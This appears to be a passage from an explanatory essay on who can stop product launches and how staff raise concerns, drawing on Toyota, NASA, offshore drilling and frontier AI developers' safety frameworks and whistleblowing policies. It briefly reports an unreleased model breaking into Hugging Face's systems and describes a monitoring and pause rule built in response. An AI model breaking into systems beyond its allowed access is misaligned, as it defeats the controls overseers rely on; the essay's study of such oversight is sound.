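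The choice also determines who has to prove what. In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Managers treated the strike as a maintenance matter, while worried engineers tried to get photographs of the wing in orbit. The board that investigated the shuttle's loss found that these engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They needed the photographs to do that, but managers didn't pursue them because nobody had shown that there was a problem.

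An approval rule has problems of its own. People who sign forty forms a month stop reading them, and an approver can block a product for weeks by not answering, without having to defend an objection. OpenAI was evidently worried about the second problem. Its rules, described below, let company leaders decide without waiting for their safety advisers, so the advisers cannot "filibuster".

The supplier could require approval for products that affect people in debt and let everything else launch unless someone objects. It would still want a right to object after approval, because an approval is based only on what the approvers knew when they signed.

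### Toyota's cord

The best-known right to stop work belongs to car workers at Toyota, who pull a cord along the assembly line when they spot a defect or fall behind. A light comes on above the work station, on a board called the *andon* (Japanese for "lantern"), and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that station, usually within a minute. If they fix the problem by then, the leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line halts until the problem is fixed.

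Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that a worker pulled the cord that can stop the line nearly a dozen times a shift on average. Typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. So workers mostly use the cord to call for help, and an unnecessary pull takes a minute of the team leader's time.

Mishina's case also describes an exception. The plant had a recurring problem with defective seats. Everyone already knew about it and it took too long to fix on the line, so managers let those cars continue and had them repaired afterwards. Cars waiting for seats filled a parking area, and the problem became less urgent than it would have been if the line had stopped. A software company does much the same when it launches with a "known issue".

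Evidence that the cord improves quality is encouraging, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes made at the same time. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed GM plant in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers. By the end of 1986 its productivity was more than twice that of the old plant and higher than at any other GM factory, as Paul Adler reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 1993. But besides installing the cord, Toyota had retrained the supervisors, reorganised the work into teams and promised to avoid layoffs. GM struggled for years to get similar results at its other plants, including some where it installed the cord.

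On an assembly line, a badly fitted seat is a visible, common problem with a known remedy, so workers and team leaders get plenty of practice in handling it. With launches, by contrast, the supplier's ethics lead may see one serious problem a year and may be wrong about it. The supplier can still copy the assembly line's procedure, in which someone signals a problem, a person with the authority to help comes quickly, and work stops only if the two of them can't resolve it in the time available.

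### Stop-work authority

In oil and gas, construction and other hazardous industries, many companies give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks dangerous. US federal rules adopted in 2013 require offshore operators to let everyone on a platform or rig stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger has passed or never existed, and the rules require a written record of that decision.

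These rules allow a wide range of people to stop work and make clear what happens immediately afterwards. However, the trigger is imminent harm, which is too narrow for an ethics function. A family that runs out of money four months after agreeing to a repayment plan has suffered real harm, but nobody would call it imminent on launch day. The reviewer may also be responsible for keeping the work on schedule.

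The regulators were responding to the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven people in April 2010. Workers there already had the authority to stop a job. On the evening of the explosion, the crew ran a pressure test to check that the well was sealed. The readings indicated that it wasn't, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. Nobody used the authority to stop the job, at least partly because those who had it thought the test had succeeded.

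There is little good evidence on how far stop-work authority reduces accidents. Companies tend to introduce it along with new training and supervision, and a site that records many stops may be unusually dangerous or may have more candid workers. A 2018 study by Weber and colleagues in *Safety Science*, whose title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", examined what helps and hinders workers in using this authority. Workers who feel that way have a strong practical reason not to use their formal right to stop work.

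### NASA's independent engineers

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Investigators concluded that the shuttle programme had too much control over its own safety standards. The managers responsible for cost and schedule could also grant waivers, which let a flight go ahead even though it failed a technical requirement.

The investigators recommended taking that power away from them. A new technical authority would be responsible for the requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This goes further than a right to object, because a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need a waiver from someone who gained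 nothing from the flight.

NASA created a technical authority in 2005 and soon reorganised it. The agency settled on separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, each with a reporting line outside the programmes. If a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up both reporting lines, as far as the head of the agency if necessary.

In June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Neither fought the decision further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

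This is a very good example of how to override a stop. The objectors put their view in writing, and the most senior person made the decision himself, explained it publicly, and had a plan in case he was wrong. The safe landing doesn't prove he was right, because foam had hit earlier shuttles too, and their safe returns had helped persuade managers that it was harmless.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the new authority worked either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions and none in the 22 that followed Columbia, but if the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA had also redesigned the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, which could explain any drop in risk. Like the case for independent compliance officers in healthcare, the case for the technical authority depends mainly on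 a conflict of interest, which the investigators documented.

### How many reviewers should be able to stop a launch?

Suppose five reviewers independently examine each product, and any one of them can stop the launch. Each reviewer spots a real danger half the time and wrongly objects to 5% of safe products.

A launch goes ahead only if none of the five reviewers objects. All five miss a dangerous product about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so they catch 97% of dangers. All five pass a safe product 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so they stop 23% of safe launches.

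If a reviewer who spots a danger speaks up only one time in five, each has a 10% chance of both noticing a danger and stopping the launch. Together they catch 41% of dangers, even though they are as good at noticing them as before. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers withhold mistaken objections just as often, and it also includes a rule that requires two people to stop a launch.

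| Rule | Dangerous launches stopped | Safe launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who always speaks up | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of five, always speaking up | 97% | 23% |
| Any two of five, always speaking up | 81% | 2% |
| Any one of five, speaking up one time in five | 41% | 5% |
| Any two of five, speaking up one time in five | 8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two objections to stop a launch looks worthwhile in a firm where staff speak up, because it removes nearly all the false alarms and still catches four dangers in five. The same rule is nearly useless in a firm where people mostly keep quiet. Most companies don't know how candid their staff are, so they should let one person stop a launch and limit the disruption that mistaken stops cause.

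False alarms will be common. If 50 launches in 1,000 are dangerous, five candid reviewers stop 48 of those and 215 safe ones, so more than four stops in five are false alarms. These add over six days to the average launch if each takes a month to clear, but less than half a day if each takes two days. This is why Toyota allows a minute before the line stops, and why the supplier's rule needs a deadline for a first answer.

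The 97% figure also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which they rarely do. Suppose all five read the same summary of the chatbot, written by the product team, and in only 60% of dangerous cases does the summary include the detail that reveals the danger. Each reviewer notices that detail five times in six when it is there, but can't catch the danger when it is missing. Each reviewer still catches half of all dangers, as before, but the five together catch only 60%, and fifty more reviewers reading the same summary wouldn't raise that figure.

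At the supplier, the missing detail would be the instruction to recover arrears quickly. The remedy is to give the reviewers different things to look at. One could read the chatbot's instructions, another could read the raw transcripts, and a third could spend an afternoon with the call-centre staff who talk to people in debt. They should also write down their views before they meet, because a confident first speaker can sway the other four. If all five report to the executive who wants the launch, they may all stay silent, and even 41% would then be an overestimate.

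### The written rules at frontier developers

The largest AI developers have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These rules cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and would not apply to repayment plans. How the rules are written does not show whether the companies followed them.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, gives the final decision on a launch to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Before that decision, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the model's test results and safeguards, and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The decision-maker may accept whatever risk remains. Company leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

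OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on May 28, 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, still leaves the final decision within the company on what risk is acceptable to its leaders (OpenAI, 2026). It looks stricter because under it the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

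Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) requires decisions from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it, these two judge whether it is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy as a result. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so on a natural reading the officer can block one by refusing. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. Risk reports come out every three to six months, with extra analysis for a significantly more capable model, so they are not a check that every release must pass.

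At Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, a group called the Launch Review forum must approve a model before its release, while separate reviews cover the many applications built on these models (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) had already made general release conditional on the responsible governance body approving a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026, added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

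Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, covers the deployment decision and how staff can report concerns. Under the first edition, published a year earlier, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving a recommendation and the test results. Microsoft also promised in that edition to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. For its AI products more generally, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking before release that teams have dealt with the risks.

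| Developer | Latest framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, with a legal companion from May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Internal experts, through a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, by its ordinary authority |
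| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | The teams that prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | Little published detail |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Staff who assess the model | Executives or their delegates, under the 2025 edition | Senior management and the board, by their ordinary authority |

OpenAI gives its board the most explicit power, which is to reverse a decision or order a different course of action. According to OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee receives a briefing on the safety evaluations for major releases and, with the full board, can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. But the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require leaders to notify the committee each time they reject the advisory group's recommendation. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, but this helps only if it knows when to ask.

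### Promises that depend on competitors

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

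Under its present policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may drop the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their level of protection.

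Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to launch would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it remains free to do so, but this is a statement of intent. It argues that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones and loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. That could well be true, but any developer can make the same argument about any other, and each is likely to overestimate its own care.

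Anthropic adds a check on the argument most open to abuse, that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on this claim, the chief executive and the officer can't approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also explicitly approve it. In ordinary cases, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

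A similar clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that lowering its requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders can then see that the company has relaxed a rule. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, stating that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

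### What staff below the top can do

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules, no employee below executive level can stop a release unless the chief executive delegates the decision to them. Google's rules leave the decision to a forum, and Microsoft's 2025 rules left it to executives or people they chose. A researcher at any of these companies who discovers a danger just before a launch therefore has to persuade someone else to stop it.

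Staff have ways to find out what their leaders are deciding. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so someone who asks could discover that leaders went ahead against advice. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all regular staff. Until July 2026, its policy required it to give all regular staff the complete version. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Those reasons are reasonable, but fewer people can now check the full argument. Both companies also let employees report breaches of the rules. A report starts an investigation but doesn't delay the launch.

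Among these companies' rules, the one closest to Toyota's cord applies to training. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

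This rule has several of the strong answers in the supplier's table. A likely violation triggers it, the deadline is short, and doubt leads to a pause. Staff can act without first convincing the chief executive that a danger is real. But software raises the alarm, so an employee with a private worry can't trigger it, and OpenAI hasn't specified who may restart the work or who hears about it. The rule covers training and evaluation runs but not launches.

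OpenAI's launch rules may change soon. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company was expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability, which requires safeguards during development as well. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite would be a good opportunity to extend the 30-minute rule to releases, with more time to investigate.

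### Delay, overrides and disowned risk

Executives who resist stop rights usually worry about delay, and the example of the five reviewers supports that worry. If any one of the five can stop a launch, the firm will hold up nearly a quarter of its safe products. Time limits shorten the delays, but if the launch goes ahead automatically after ten days, an executive who dislikes the objection only has to wait. The limit should instead be a deadline for the reviewer. At the supplier, a case still undecided after ten days would go to the chief executive, and the chatbot would stay on hold.

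A partial or staged release can make the dispute smaller. If the chatbot launched for bills and tariffs only, the ethics lead's objection would no longer stop the whole project. This doesn't work for every product, since a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can't get them back from the people who downloaded them.

A right to stop a launch can also fail if executives routinely override it. Staff then no longer raise objections, and the firm is left with a rule that it can show to regulators but that nobody uses. Counting overrides isn't enough to tell whether this has happened. When reviewers are candid and few products are dangerous, most stops are false alarms, so an executive who lifts 80% of them may be doing the job well.

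It is more useful to record why each stop ended. The objector may have withdrawn it after seeing new evidence, the engineers may have fixed the fault, or the executive may have launched while the objector still thought the product dangerous. A board needs to see the cases in the last group, which are overrides. Requiring written reasons makes careless overrides less likely, since an executive who cites a July deadline can imagine having to defend that reason in court. Company lawyers may advise writing very little for the same reason, so the rule should specify what the record must contain.

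Notice to the board is most useful before release, when directors can still act on it. They will often lack the technical knowledge to judge the dispute, and a board that receives fifty notices a year will skim them. Two or three a year, each with a page in the objector's own words, would be manageable. If the supplier's board later learns that customers are missing payments, it can also check whether anyone predicted it.

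The objection that managers will stop taking responsibility for risk is the most troubling, because good reviewers could make the problem worse. Once the ethics lead can stop the chatbot, the product manager may assume that a product nobody has stopped is safe, and check it less carefully. That assumption is not supported by the calculation, in which five reviewers who usually keep quiet raise no objection to 59% of dangerous products.

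Before NASA accepts a risk to human life, the technical authorities must agree, the programme manager must formally accept the risk, and the people who will be exposed to it must consent. The technical authorities' agreement therefore doesn't relieve the manager of responsibility. The supplier could likewise ask its product manager to sign a short statement before the review meeting, listing the harms that remain and explaining why they are acceptable.

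The supplier can't so easily copy the requirement for consent, because astronauts know what they are agreeing to, but a customer who is behind on the electricity bill doesn't know that the chatbot has an instruction about arrears. The supplier could show the repayment plans to a debt-advice charity before launch and give the charity's answer to everyone who has the right to stop the launch.

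## Why staff stay silent and how internal reporting channels work

On the Thursday before launch, an engineer at the electricity supplier reads some test transcripts. In one, the chatbot urges a customer to choose the highest monthly instalment, just after he has said he is skipping meals. The engineer has no authority to stop the launch, and the people who have it haven't read the transcript.

An engineer with a safety concern can tell someone, say nothing, or look for another job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called speaking up "voice" and leaving "exit", and argued that loyalty makes people try voice before they leave.

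### Reasons for silence

The engineer may doubt the evidence. One bad transcript out of several hundred could be a fluke, and a colleague who knows the rules on debt may already have looked at it. Staff at a frontier developer often have less evidence, because the accident they fear may never have happened anywhere. Waiting for better evidence feels responsible, but the launch may happen before they get it.

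Staff also stay silent out of fear. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble may struggle to find similar work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, workers who report danger or wrongdoing inside or outside their firm. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for better reporting policies, quotes an anonymous employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official channel. A former employee said managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report, so even asking about the system carried a risk.

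Loyalty can keep people quiet too. Many safety researchers chose their employer because they thought it was more careful than its rivals. Criticising the company might hurt colleagues they like and help a competitor they trust less.

Others stay silent because they believe speaking up will change nothing. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the AI race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

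A rough calculation shows why the belief that reporting won't help matters as much as fear. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, a 10% chance that reporting a real danger would get it fixed, and a 5% chance of losing a job worth $400,000 for reporting it. Reporting then has an expected loss of $20,000 and a 5% chance of preventing harm, so it is worthwhile only if the engineer values preventing the harm at more than $400,000. Either halving the risk of dismissal or doubling the chance that a report leads to a fix would lower that figure to $200,000. A company that ignores reports will still receive very few, even if it never punishes anyone for making them.

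Nobody has good figures for how common silence is at AI companies. In October 2026 the Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, published a survey in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist as a reason and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

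This poll is weak evidence. Its question covered doubts about a product's capability and accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who stayed silent during an exaggerated demonstration would count. The marketing firm that ran it also benefits from a striking number, and the AI workers it polled are not a random sample of the people who train frontier models.

The 82% figure isn't clearly unusual, either. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue with a boss. About a quarter of them mentioned futility as a reason. That study was also small, but it suggests that silence at work isn't peculiar to AI.

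### What Edmondson found in hospitals and a factory

Psychological safety is team members' belief that colleagues won't punish them for raising a problem or admitting an error. Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, did the best-known research on it.

In a study published in 1996, Edmondson compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. Over six months, medical researchers counted drug errors by reviewing charts and asking staff to report them, while Edmondson surveyed staff about their managers and teamwork. She expected the best-run units to have the fewest errors, but they had the most.

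Edmondson then sent in an interviewer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results. Nurses in some units treated mistakes as normal and talked about them, while nurses in others expected to get into trouble for them and hid them. The more open units had higher error counts, so Edmondson concluded that they were probably detecting more errors rather than making more.

In a hypothetical hospital, staff on one ward feel safe reporting errors, while staff on another are afraid to. The first group makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, so the hospital records 16. The second makes 40 and reports 20%, so the hospital records eight. A manager who looked only at the records would wrongly conclude that the second ward was safer.

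In a larger study, published in 1999, Edmondson examined 51 teams at an office furniture company. Team members answered survey questions, such as whether colleagues held mistakes against them, and people outside each team rated its work. Members of psychologically safer teams more often asked for feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods, and the teams that did these things got better ratings. Confidence in the team's abilities did not explain the difference.

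Both studies found associations, and a team may come to feel safe because it performs well. The eight units were also a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each one really made. But a later George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, points the same way. It covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits.

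Applying this to AI companies takes some care. A nurse who admits to giving the wrong dose asks less of an employer than a safety researcher who wants a company to give up a product worth billions. Edmondson measured whether people felt safe within a team, but a safety researcher may trust every close colleague and still fear the executive who set the launch date. In the 2010s, Google staff studied about 180 of the company's teams and ranked psychological safety first among the factors that made them effective, but they did not study whether anyone could stop a dangerous release.

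If reported concerns double after a new manager arrives, the supplier's board could treat the increase as a possible sign that the manager has made staff more willing to speak up.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal what the company hasn't made public, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing secret. Companies have a good reason for confidentiality agreements, since a former employee could otherwise explain how to get round a model's safeguards, but that reason doesn't justify banning criticism.

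Equity can discourage staff from speaking up even if their contracts don't restrict what they say. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. If a researcher is granted $800,000 of equity that vests evenly over four years and the company dismisses her after two, she loses $400,000.

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten equity that its staff had already earned. Its exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

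Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on May 17. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from their own promise. Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

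OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it didn't have to, because most people would sign rather than risk most of their savings, and the secrecy made it hard for them to find out what had happened to anyone who refused.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that only seven gave their names. The prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

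The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to support "a culture of open criticism", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes it
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

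The Hill reports that the signatories argued ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them enough, because these laws concern illegal activity and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. The supplier's engineer would face the same gap, since the repayment plans are legal.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who wrongly decides that other processes have failed could publish something dangerous that nobody can take back. The signatories partly addressed this risk by accepting that people should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, which gives companies a reason to build one.

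Staff at Google DeepMind were still fighting a lifetime non-disparagement clause in November 2026. They petitioned their managers to remove it so they could discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post. Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause after people left. It had begun dropping the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one said if Google couldn't enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

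*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive then gave UK staff the same assurance about people who leave. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military and Israeli government contracts, had already criticised the company despite the clause. She had been prepared for dismissal, but said the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

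Google's assurance helps people in Liguori's position, but it doesn't cover current staff, and future executives could reverse it for the old contracts. Confidentiality is a separate duty, so a former researcher might be free to call Google reckless but not to publish the test result that shows it. Companies do sometimes enforce such clauses. A former Meta director faces fines of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies.

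### What should happen to a report

Most people who report a concern outside their organisation have already raised it internally. AIWI cites a 2021 report in which three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had done so. AIWI also reviewed cases from AI and technology companies and found that most followed the same pattern. These cases leave out people whose employers fixed the problem and people who never spoke up, so they can't show how often internal channels work. They suggest, however, that companies usually get a chance to act before staff report externally.

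Suppose the supplier has a good channel, and the engineer uses it on Thursday evening. The engineer fills in an online form, describing what happened and what harm might follow, but doesn't have to provide proof or name a law that was broken. The engineer attaches the transcript and gives no name. A case number and password let the engineer answer an investigator's questions anonymously. An outside company runs the form, so the supplier's IT staff can't look up who logged in.

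Even so, the product manager may be able to guess who sent it if only three engineers have read that transcript. The investigator can reduce this risk by requesting several hundred transcripts, so that the request doesn't single one out.

Anyone investigating a complaint about a chatbot should report to someone other than the executive who funded it, and needs help from a person who understands language models. If the complaint is about the chief executive, the investigator should report directly to the board. The board should also receive regular figures on how many complaints staff made, what resulted from them, and how many people left after complaining.

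Widely used standards give a company seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the reporter what it has done. That is too slow if the report concerns a supplier's chatbot that launches on Monday. Whoever reads new reports therefore needs to check each one for a deadline and pass urgent cases the same day to someone who can stop a launch. The investigation can then continue within the usual three months.

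The investigator should explain the outcome even if it disappoints the engineer. For example, the transcript may have come from an old version, and the engineers had already removed the instruction about arrears. An engineer who hears this will probably report the next problem, but one who hears nothing will assume that nobody read the form. A right of appeal to a board committee helps when the explanation is poor.

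Retaliation can come long after a report, as a dull assignment or a disappointing appraisal. A company can look for it by checking the reporter's pay, ratings and duties for at least a year, but only if it knows who the reporter is. An engineer who reports a concern may therefore have to choose between anonymity and monitoring, or trust only the investigator with their name.

### What frontier developers promise

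According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier developer with a public whistleblowing policy in July 2025. The Initiative launched a campaign that month to get other developers to follow, arguing that such policies contain no trade secrets and that staff and outsiders can't judge a policy they can't read. According to The Information, one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

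By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. The Future of Life Institute scored all nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good system. The table gives some of the results for the five highest scorers.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all features | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous reports with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
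| Separate route for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to an independent body | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring for retaliation afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
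| Published measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these scores, no company promises all three of anonymous follow-up, a separate route for complaints about executives, and a reply by a fixed date. A researcher at Anthropic who suspected the chief executive of hiding a test result could report it anonymously, but the policy offers no separate route for complaints about executives. At OpenAI, the researcher would have that route and a fixed date for a reply, but no clear promise of anonymous follow-up.

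The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some zeros may reflect a badly written policy rather than a missing feature. OpenAI, for example, got full marks for using an outside provider, and such hotlines commonly allow two-way anonymous messages. Google's policy isn't public, so its scores depend heavily on its own survey answers. An earlier Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies put Google among the bottom three, according to AIWI.

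OpenAI's low mark for impartiality fits a complaint in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from late 2025, that the company's internal reports went through its legal team. Sending reports through lawyers creates the conflict of interest that led American health regulators to separate compliance officers from general counsel. This conflict is a stronger reason to keep reports out of the legal department than to keep the whole ethics function out of it.

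A good policy may also make little difference in practice. The institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not handled whistleblowers as their policies promised. They criticised Meta most sharply.

Staff would learn more from results than from promises. The institute considers it good practice for a company to publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would be much better evidence than the Movchan poll, but none of the nine companies scored anything for measuring how well its system works. By contrast, AIWI reports that 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

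### Staying or leaving

On October 8, 2026, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He argued that safety work at these companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He said that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and he asked those who stay to consider whether they are doing the same.

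Bengio has an interest in whether insiders stay or leave. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build safer AI, and wrote that it lacks time "and people like you". But he accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained most effectively. The five reviewers who each spot half of all dangers together catch 97%. If one leaves and is replaced by someone who never objects, the other four still catch 94%. If four are replaced in this way, the last one catches only 50%. The general departure that Bengio wants could therefore weaken a firm's ability to catch dangers far more than a single resignation would.

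However, most staff at frontier developers can't stop a launch, as those reviewers could. If executives ignore the five, the firm loses nothing when they leave. Their presence may even do harm by reassuring customers and regulators that careful people are in charge.

Some people have combined voice and exit. When Coxon resigned, important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning that AI companies may be heading for catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They kept their access and showed colleagues that they could say such things openly. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety,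 which an insider can't fix. An outside evaluator can criticise several companies at once, but depends on them for access.

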